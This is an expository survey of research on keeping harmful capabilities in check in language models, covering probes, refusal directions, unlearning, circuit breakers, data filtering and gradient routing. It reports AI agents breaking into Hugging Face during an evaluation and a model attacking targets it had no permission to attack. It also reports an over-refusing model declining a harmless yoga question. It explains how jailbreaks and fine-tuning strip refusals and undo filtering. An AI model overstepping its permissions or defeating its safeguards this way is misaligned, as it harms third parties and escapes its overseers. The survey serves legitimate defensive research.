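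Developers also test models without the safeguards that surround them in a product. OpenAI measured how often a model given a difficult or impossible task attacked targets it did not have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Developers who keep a dangerous model therefore also need to contain it during testing.

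Some less restricted models have users outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.) Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is not necessarily a helpful-only model, because removing an outside filter does not undo a model's training to refuse. But in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

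OpenAI's rules for its most dangerous models also cover internal use. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model's cybersecurity capability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this rating, then isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved copies, monitored everything it did and paused internal work that didn't comply.

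A developer that releases a restricted model still has to guard an unrestricted one. The added danger depends on what the restriction consists of. If the released model still has the capability and only refuses to use it, a thief who stole its weights could probably train the refusals away, as Panfilov and colleagues did with open models. Stealing the helpful-only version instead would save the thief a little work. That version adds more risk from employees or intruders who can send it prompts but can't copy or retrain it.

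Deleting the helpful-only version after each round of tests would reduce that second risk, and the developer could recreate it when needed. But if the developer had truly removed a capability from the released model, the original would be the only dangerous copy. The developer would then have to destroy the original or guard it for as long as they wanted to use it to produce harmful text or reference answers.

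### Human authors and smaller models

People could write the harmful examples instead. In the Gopher experiment, they wrote the data for the classifier, and their questions drew more offensive replies than the red model's questions did with the simple prompt. Human red-teamers have also discovered strategies that, according to Panfilov and colleagues, automated methods do not naturally produce. OpenAI still tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from human red-teamers and real users.

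But people write slowly and miss things. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in the red model's questions that most often led to offensive replies, and 35 of them never appeared in what the human adversaries had written. For weapons, the writers would also have to be experts willing to produce a large collection of detailed instructions. This would avoid the need for a dangerous model, but the collection would itself be dangerous, and somebody would have to guard it. The experts would also have to write more whenever the list of forbidden content changed, whereas a helpful-only model can produce new examples from the revised list.

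A weaker model may be able to write some of these prompts. The 7-billion-parameter Gopher model drew out offensive replies about as often as the 280-billion-parameter version, and its questions were more varied. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, rebuilt the method with smaller, publicly available models. These results concern offensive language, which small models can produce well. Attackers generally need more ability when the target is hard to attack successfully, and their success falls sharply once the target is more capable than they are.

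A small model trained only on the relevant chemistry might write adequate training text for a classifier, and it would be useless to a thief who wanted help with hacking. It would still have the chemistry capability that worries the developer, though perhaps in a weaker form than a frontier model. It also couldn't replace the helpful-only version in capability tests, because Anthropic could only learn whether Opus 5 could run an influence campaign by having a version of Opus 5 try.

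## Probes and directions that represent harm inside a model

The first classifier in Anthropic's newer safeguards is a probe, a small classifier that takes little compute and uses a model's activations as input instead of its text. It can work only if the model represents harm internally in a form simple enough for a small classifier to detect.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer before. In a large model, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and much research on probes assumes that a concept such as harm corresponds to a direction in that space.

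### Finding a direction

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers, so it could be plotted as a point on a graph. Two harmful requests produce the points (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two harmless ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4). This difference of means is the direction from harmless to harmful.

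We score a request by multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of the direction, adding the results and dividing by the direction's length, which is 5. The harmful requests score 6.6 and 6.2, and the harmless ones score 1.6 and 1.2. The midpoint between the two groups is 3.9. A new request at (4, 3) scores 4.8, which is above that, so it counts as harmful.

A linear probe learns its direction by training. It computes the probability of harm as

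p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights and b sets the threshold. If w and b start at zero, every request gets a probability of 0.5. Each example then changes w by its activation times the error, which is 1 − 0.5 for a harmful request and 0 − 0.5 for a harmless one. In the example, the four changes add up to (4, 5) − (1, 1), or (3, 4), so the first step of training moves the weights exactly along the difference of means. Later steps set the threshold and turn the direction if another one separates the groups better.

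Developers can use such a direction to detect harm, as above, or to steer the model away from it. Subtracting (3, 4) from the harmful request at (3, 6) gives (0, 2), the activation of one of the harmless requests, which the later layers then process. Developers can also train the model so that its later layers can't use its activations on harmful text.

All these uses require the model to process the two groups differently. If it didn't, the averages would be equal and the direction would be (0, 0). Similarly, negative guidance subtracts nothing when a model hasn't learned the words in the prompt. People or another model can supply the labels, but labels can't create a difference in the activations.

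### Harmfulness and refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied the difference of means to 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. It found one direction in each model that largely controlled refusal. Erasing that direction made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. More recently, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) used the same method with 450 prompts of each kind.

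A model with safety training refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so a difference in its activations between the two groups could represent either the harm in the request or the coming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) told these apart by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token before the answer starts.

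When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, they were close to those for harmless requests that it answered. The activations thus reflected harm at the earlier position and refusal at the later one. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

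Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues designed a question to separate their effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model answered "No". It answered "Certainly" when the harmfulness direction was added, but still answered "No" when the refusal direction was added. So the refusal direction pushes the model towards refusal wording and generally doesn't change whether it classifies the request as harmful.

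Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes Latent Guard, a detector that uses the harmfulness signal. On jailbreaks that used persuasion against the model Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75 percent of the time, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, was right 17.8 percent of the time. The harmfulness signal also survived fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful instructions. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In a Llama 3.1 model, the two directions differed most in the late layers.

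These results support the premise that a model's internal representations are often a good indicator of harm, since the model can represent a request as harmful even while complying with it. They also show that a model's tendency to refuse can change without much change in its ability to recognise harm.

### Probes in deployed systems

Probes need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

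Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe for Claude on synthetic conversations, each with a single label. When two conversations start identically but only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the harmless beginning. To avoid this, they gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. The weight is proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. A passage that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can rate the beginning as harmless with almost no increase in its training loss.

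On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers, the best probe missed about 1.4 percent of attacks. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so combining their scores caught more attacks than either alone.

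*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) covers cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask very similar questions. Experts picked and labelled short attacks and harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

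The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens. It missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long inputs. In a long input, if 100 tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still about −1. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores of ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed only 3 percent of the long attacks and needed no long training examples, which would have made training 22 times as expensive.

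The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each request was an attack. The model and the selected probe, which read that model's activations, both missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. But the model wrongly flagged 14.1 percent of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, while the probe flagged 6.7 percent. The model's activations may therefore contain a finer distinction than its answers show, similar to the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between detecting flaws and stating them. However, the comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on the experts' labels and the model had only a fixed prompt.

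The probe missed 42 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as parts of a story, while Flash missed 21 percent. Sending Flash only the cases where the probe was uncertain, about 8 percent of the total, gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

If Google removed Gemini's knowledge of cyberattacks, these probes would probably have less to detect, but the model would also be less useful to an attacker.

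### Choosing what to disrupt

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an unlearning method along with its questions about dangerous knowledge. Like Erasure of Language Memory, the method's first version contrasted an expert with a novice, but it used the model's activations to do so. It compared the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism". Training then pushed the activations on hazardous text in the direction from expert to novice.

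The final version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses a random direction instead. Write h(x) for the activation at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(x) for the same activation in a frozen copy of the original. The training adds together two penalties,

‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²,

where u is a fixed random direction, c is a large number and α sets the balance. The first penalty moves activations on the forget set to an arbitrary distant point, which later layers can't turn into a useful answer. The second keeps activations on the retain set where they were.

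Both versions brought scores on the dangerous questions close to chance. With the first version, a model called Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on biology, where guessing gives 25 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent.

With RMU, the knowledge of the harm is in the forget set, which for biology consists of research papers, and in the model's existing activations. Choosing where to move the activations doesn't require this knowledge. If the model represented hazardous and ordinary text in the same way, training couldn't move the activations for one without moving those for the other. RMU did much of its damage to subjects close to the hazardous ones, such as introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was general encyclopedia text and did little to protect them.

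A model treated this way must also still recognise the hazardous subject, because it has to answer questions on that subject badly and other questions well. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget set in a harmless question can make the model misbehave, much as a backdoor trigger does. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a direction that represents truth instead of a random one, and the models became more truthful while scoring worse on the dangerous questions.

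A model can score low even when its weights are unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations only while the model runs, which leaves all the knowledge in the weights. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent and its MMLU score by less than one point.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aimed at harmful answers in general. They had an uncensored model write harmful requests and answers, then trained a copy of the model they wanted to protect with the penalty

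max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where cos is the cosine similarity between the copy's activations on this text and the original's. The penalty disappears when the two are at right angles. In two dimensions, training could move an activation from (3, 4) to (4, −3), since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) is zero. Another penalty preserves activations on harmless text.

Unlike RMU, this method uses the original model's representation of the harm to determine where the activations should go. That created a problem with Llama 3, which already refused most harmful requests and so rarely reached the internal state that the researchers wanted to block. To bring out that state so they could disrupt it, they deleted the requests from some training examples and kept the harmful answers.

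Circuit breakers cut Llama 3's average rate of harmful compliance from 38.1 to 3.8 percent across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, with very little loss on ordinary tasks. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that these tests probably overestimate the method's robustness.

Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same examples and used them to stop an answer as soon as a probe flagged a token as harmful. Averaged over five test conditions, attacks on a Mistral model succeeded 80.6 percent of the time with ordinary refusal training, 19.0 percent with a linear probe, 14.3 percent with a small neural network probe and 11.2 percent with circuit breakers. The two probes and circuit breakers refused about the same share of harmless requests. The attackers didn't know about the probes, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the probes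 work, but the results suggest that detecting harm and disrupting it can use much of the same information.

### How much exposure a good direction needs

If these methods use a model's own representation of harm, a model trained on more harmful text might be easier to make safe. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. 4chan's share ranged from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each level.

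They then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, small units within the layers that combine information from different tokens. They chose the heads whose activations best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They also tried two kinds of fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

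The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on 10 percent 4chan text. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are collections of prompts, and the scores measure how toxic the models' continuations are, from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | Toxigen, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
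|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the models whose training data included 4chan were more toxic than those trained only on filtered text. After every treatment they were less toxic, though supervised fine-tuning made little difference to either group. With strong steering, their Toxigen score fell to 2.6, compared with 19.8 for the filtered-text models.

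The steering that produced the 2.6 also raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the steered model gave the correct next token, on a geometric average, only about 54 percent of the probability it had given before. Weak steering is better evidence because it lowered the Toxigen score to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, while the models without 4chan text still scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88.

With steering, exposure to 4chan data clearly improved the trade-off between toxicity and general ability on one test, but only slightly on Real Toxicity Prompts. There, medium steering of the 4chan models gave a score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the other models gave practically the same result, 13.3 at 2.88. The advantage was clearer with DPO, where the 4chan models' toxicity fell much further on both tests and the loss hardly differed.

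Li and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of overlapping features. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles to each other. If the direction for toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the direction for informal writing, subtracting 10 units of toxicity also removes 8 units of informality. With a similarity of 0.2, it removes only 2. A model that has seen very little toxic text may represent toxicity in a direction that it shares with more common concepts, so that strong steering away from toxicity damages them too.

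They tested this idea in a tiny model that had to represent 12 features in 4 dimensions. For each feature, they measured the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, with any other. Geometry alone keeps the average of this measure above

√[(12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)] ≈ 0.43.

One group of features overlapped heavily with the others when it was rare in the training data, and the overlap fell as the group became more common.

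The evidence from the billion-parameter models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head to recognise toxic text. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in a model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in one trained without it, and more heads reached high accuracy. This suggests that the model trained with 4chan text represented toxicity more clearly, but doesn't show that its representation of toxicity overlapped less with other concepts.

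Toxicity after steering also rose again when 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training text, though it stayed below that of the models trained without 4chan. Overlap doesn't obviously explain this, since the models' ability to detect toxicity kept improving as the share grew. Perhaps the models became so inclined to write toxic text that the same amount of steering was no longer enough. Li and colleagues recommend finding the best share by experiment.

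Even the models trained only on filtered text had a usable direction, and strong steering halved their Toxigen score. Filters miss some toxic text, so these models had probably seen a little of it. The experiment therefore shows that more exposure can improve a direction, but not how well steering would work with no exposure. The method is also less useful when other people have the weights, because they can leave out the steering and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had never added the forum text.

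Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed toxic documents from two large collections of training text. Models trained on the filtered text wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, as one would expect if producing and recognising abuse draw on the same knowledge. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, adds that removing toxic text can also marginalise minority dialects and mentions of minority groups.

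When Longpre and colleagues filtered training data for quality, the models became worse at recognising toxic text and wrote more of it. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that recognises toxic text poorly will write less of it.

Steering can also work without an internal direction for harm. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, make small random changes to the numbers that represent the user's prompt, let the model continue each version, and have an external classifier score the results for toxicity. They then move the prompt away from changes that raised toxicity and toward changes that lowered it, averaging over several changes and usually stopping within four rounds. The classifier supplies all the knowledge of what counts as toxic, so it has to be capable, but the main model doesn't have to recognise toxicity itself.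 The main model only has to be able to write something less toxic when its input changes.

### What a probe shows

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates its two groups of examples, but not that the model uses this information. In the two-dimensional example, the coordinates of both harmful requests add up to 9 and those of both harmless ones to 2, so a probe can separate them perfectly. But suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate minus the second, so they can't act on the sum. The harmful requests then give −3 and 1, and the harmless ones −2 and 2, and no threshold separates the two groups.

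The harmful and harmless examples may also differ in something other than harm. If every harmful example mentions a weapon and no harmless one does, a probe can score perfectly by detecting weapons, and would then flag a history student's question about the First World War. Harmless requests that resemble attacks, like those in the Gemini work, help rule this out.

Researchers have to change a direction and watch the output to find out whether it affects the model's behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues did with the cake question. But this shows only that the model can use the direction when somebody adds it. Their jailbreak results show that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

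A model can recognise a dangerous subject without knowing how to cause the harm. It could learn from newspapers which questions concern anthrax, for example, without learning how to grow it. *The WMDP Benchmark* therefore tested for the knowledge itself. It trained linear probes on the activations of models treated with RMU, using half of the dangerous questions, to pick the right answer out of four. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer.

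This is evidence that the models weren't just failing to output answers they still represented in a readable form. But a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated way. If harmful requests lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are (0, 0) and no straight line separates the groups. Multiplying the two coordinates does separate them, because the product is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. So a successful linear probe is stronger evidence that information is present than a failed one is that it is absent. Training a model to lower a probe's score could also make the probe fail without removing the information.

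## Keeping a capability out from the start

A developer can try to avoid teaching a model harmful knowledge, rather than removing it later, by filtering the training data. In his 2021 blog post *Filtering vs finetuning*, Jeff Wu argued against relying on this. He preferred to let models learn about a harm and then fine-tune them to respond well. He admitted that fine-tuning is more work, because developers need good examples and have to decide how the model should behave, but he thought filtering only postpones that decision. He predicted that as models improve, filtering would work less well and fine-tuning would become more effective, because better models would need fewer examples to learn the intended behaviour.

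Wu was writing about racist essays. Researchers have since tried filtering out scientific knowledge, and their results are the main evidence against the view that a model must have a capability before anyone can make it safe.

### Leaving out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological weapons. They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, which are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

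Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, compiled the list from 24,453 biology documents in WMDP's forget set. For the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, O'Brien and colleagues also tried a more selective version, which passed the flagged documents to a small classifier trained partly on examples that experts had labelled. The classifier restored about half of them. All this filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation that training took.

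A model can beat chance on the WMDP questions without knowing the subject, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent and random guessing should score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored well below the unfiltered model on the remaining questions and at chance on the added test. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

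They then fine-tuned the models on the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only by circuit breakers could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo the circuit breakers, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. This is what we would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

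Undoing this filtering by fine-tuning is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that learn from protein sequences, then restored the lost performance for about $80 even in their largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anybody who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They see getting good training text as the more serious obstacle, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. So filtering protects best where the relevant text is hard to find or write, and less well where an attacker can download it, as with published science.

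O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP documents with errors, then mixed these versions into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about biology to pick up on hints in the questions.

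### Removing single words

Dropping whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text and still lets some of the target subject through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue for filtering individual tokens instead, using the example of GPT-2, which learned a little French from stray French sentences in English documents. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any real dangerous ability, they chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closely related subject to keep.

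The researchers filtered tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the medical words in a document but is not trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical word, so the model never sees it.

The researchers measured the effect by calculating how much less training an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model with removal, the factor was over 7,000. If training this model took 7,000 hours, an unfiltered model would have reached the same level in medicine after about one hour. Document filtering gave a factor of around 30, or roughly 230 hours. Both factors grew with model size.

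The models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology. When asked ordinary health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and their wrong answers included the claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

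Rathi and Radford separately tested how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards, which the factor of 7,000 does not measure. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on the forget set. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. This advantage of document filtering over unlearning was much smaller than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, which used a larger model, a different unlearning method and test questions instead of text prediction.

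### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

If Wu was right, a model that has never read about medicine should be hard to train to refuse medical questions. This was consistent with the results of Li et al. and Longpre et al., who found that models with less exposure to toxic text are worse at recognising it.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer general ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused hardly any more of the general ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

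Rathi and Radford reconcile this with the toxicity results by pointing to a difference between the two tasks. A model with no medical training can identify medical text just by its unfamiliar words. Insults usually consist of words that the model has seen many times in harmless sentences, so identifying them requires understanding how the words are used.

They tested this explanation with linear probes. Probes on the filtered models separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But the filtered models' probes were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, since both are unfamiliar to a model trained on neither.

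A developer can accept that when the whole subject is off limits. But if the filter had removed all of virology, it would be a problem for a model that should explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a virus more infectious. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about other things missing from its training data. The experiment's general questions could not reveal this because they were about ordinary subjects.

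O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so leaving those documents out of the training data keeps the model from learning it. Rudeness and willingness to go along with harmful requests need no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content. A few examples in the prompt were enough to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The distinction fits both sets of results, and it implies that Wu's advice may be right for the racist essays he wrote about but wrong for pathogens.

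### Training against the capability

Filtering discards the dangerous documents, but in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of them in training. They too chose medicine as the target, and removed the most medical documents, totaling 20 percent of the training tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text. Gradient ascent is the reverse of ordinary training, and changes the weights so that the model is less likely to produce a given text.

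They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, the model with token removal 0.23 million, and the model with filtering and gradient ascent 2.09 million. Adding gradient ascent to filtering therefore made medicine harder to teach, multiplying the text needed by about 20. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it multiplied the text needed by only three.

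Glarou and Jaggi also varied when the suppression began, keeping the number of suppression steps the same and the damage to general ability roughly equal. The table shows how much fine-tuning was needed, as a multiple of what filtering alone required, and how much the model's errors on biology questions increased (lower is better).

| Parameters | Fine-tuning, start at 0% | Fine-tuning, start at 60% | Biology errors, start at 0% | Biology errors, start at 60% |
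|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.7 | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.8 | +0.73 | +0.96 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | 16.0 | +0.70 | +1.02 |

Starting suppression late made medicine harder to relearn at all three model sizes, but it also did more harm to biology. When suppression started at the beginning, the largest model kept about 85 percent of the added difficulty, while the middle one kept only 60 percent.

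Their tentative explanation is that a model has to form separate representations of medicine before training can selectively damage its knowledge of medicine. Early in training, medicine and everything else share the same features, so gradient ascent on medical text disrupts both. Larger models may separate the subjects sooner, which would explain why they lose less from an early start. If this is right, suppression still depends partly on the capability, because it works best on a model that has begun to learn what is being suppressed. The results in the biology column fit this explanation less well, because early suppression should have done more damage to neighbouring subjects but did less.

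The 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning come to only 0.01 percent of the text the model saw in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues used about 150 times as many in their attack, so an attacker with a modest budget could evidently fine-tune for longer. Part of the quick recovery is probably superficial, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning how they are written. At the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, though by then it did no worse than the model with token removal.

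### Confining a capability to one part of the model

A developer can also train a model to store what it learns about a dangerous subject in parameters that are easy to delete. Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea, called gradient routing, in 2024. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved version and tests it by removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

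They reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part could change. They switched the reserved part off for some of the other articles, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. They trained the whole model on the remaining articles in the usual way. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

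The method took about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general ability. The treated model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data needed. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering appears when the labels are wrong. With filtering, the model learns everything the filter misses. With gradient routing, an unlabeled biology article still changes mostly the reserved part, because that part already predicts biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled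 amount.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled a related design up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Models with modules deleted closely matched models trained on filtered data at every size. When half the training data had no labels, deleting modules removed the unwanted capabilities much more effectively than filtering did. After deletion, the modular model predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85 percent of the way through.

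Deleting a module removes the capability from the full model about as thoroughly as never teaching it, so unlearning can do more than hide what a model has learned. But the developer has to plan for this before training starts. The method also relies on the capability more than filtering does, because it uses the model's growing knowledge of a subject to sort the unlabelled documents. And it leaves the developer with both versions of the model, which Shilov and colleagues count as a benefit because trusted researchers could use the full one.

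Distillation reaches a similar result after training. It trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with a teacher whose capability an ordinary unlearning method has suppressed. The teacher's weights may still contain the knowledge, but its outputs no longer show it, so a student that copies only the outputs has little chance to learn it. The student starts as a copy of the suppressed teacher, damaged with random noise to disrupt any knowledge that remains. These students resisted relearning better than models from other unlearning methods at every attack strength tested. O'Brien and colleagues note that the tests covered models of up to 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning.

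Distillation takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, but little extra compute for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one. The teacher model had the capability even if the released student never did.

### Where the knowledge went

None of the filtered models needed to know the subject that the filter removed. This refutes the strongest version of the dependence argument, that the model being made safe must itself have the capability. Filtering still required knowledge of the subject from another source. In some experiments, that source was existing labels. Maiwald and colleagues used a public classification of organisms to identify viral proteins, and Roland and colleagues sorted documents by their archive or subject category. In other experiments, much of the knowledge came from a larger model.

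To identify what to filter out of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues used a Llama model ten times the size of the one they trained, along with a collection of relevant papers and experts who labelled examples. Rathi and Radford began with Gemma 2, which has 9 billion parameters, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the features, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the roughly 600 with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token.

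Labelling the whole training set this way would have been too expensive, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a classifier on top of a much smaller model, with 224 million parameters. They had pretrained that model themselves on text that was half medical papers. The classifier that keeps medicine out of one model therefore depends on another model trained on a lot of medical text, although in an earlier comparison this medical training made little difference to accuracy, and making the model larger helped more.

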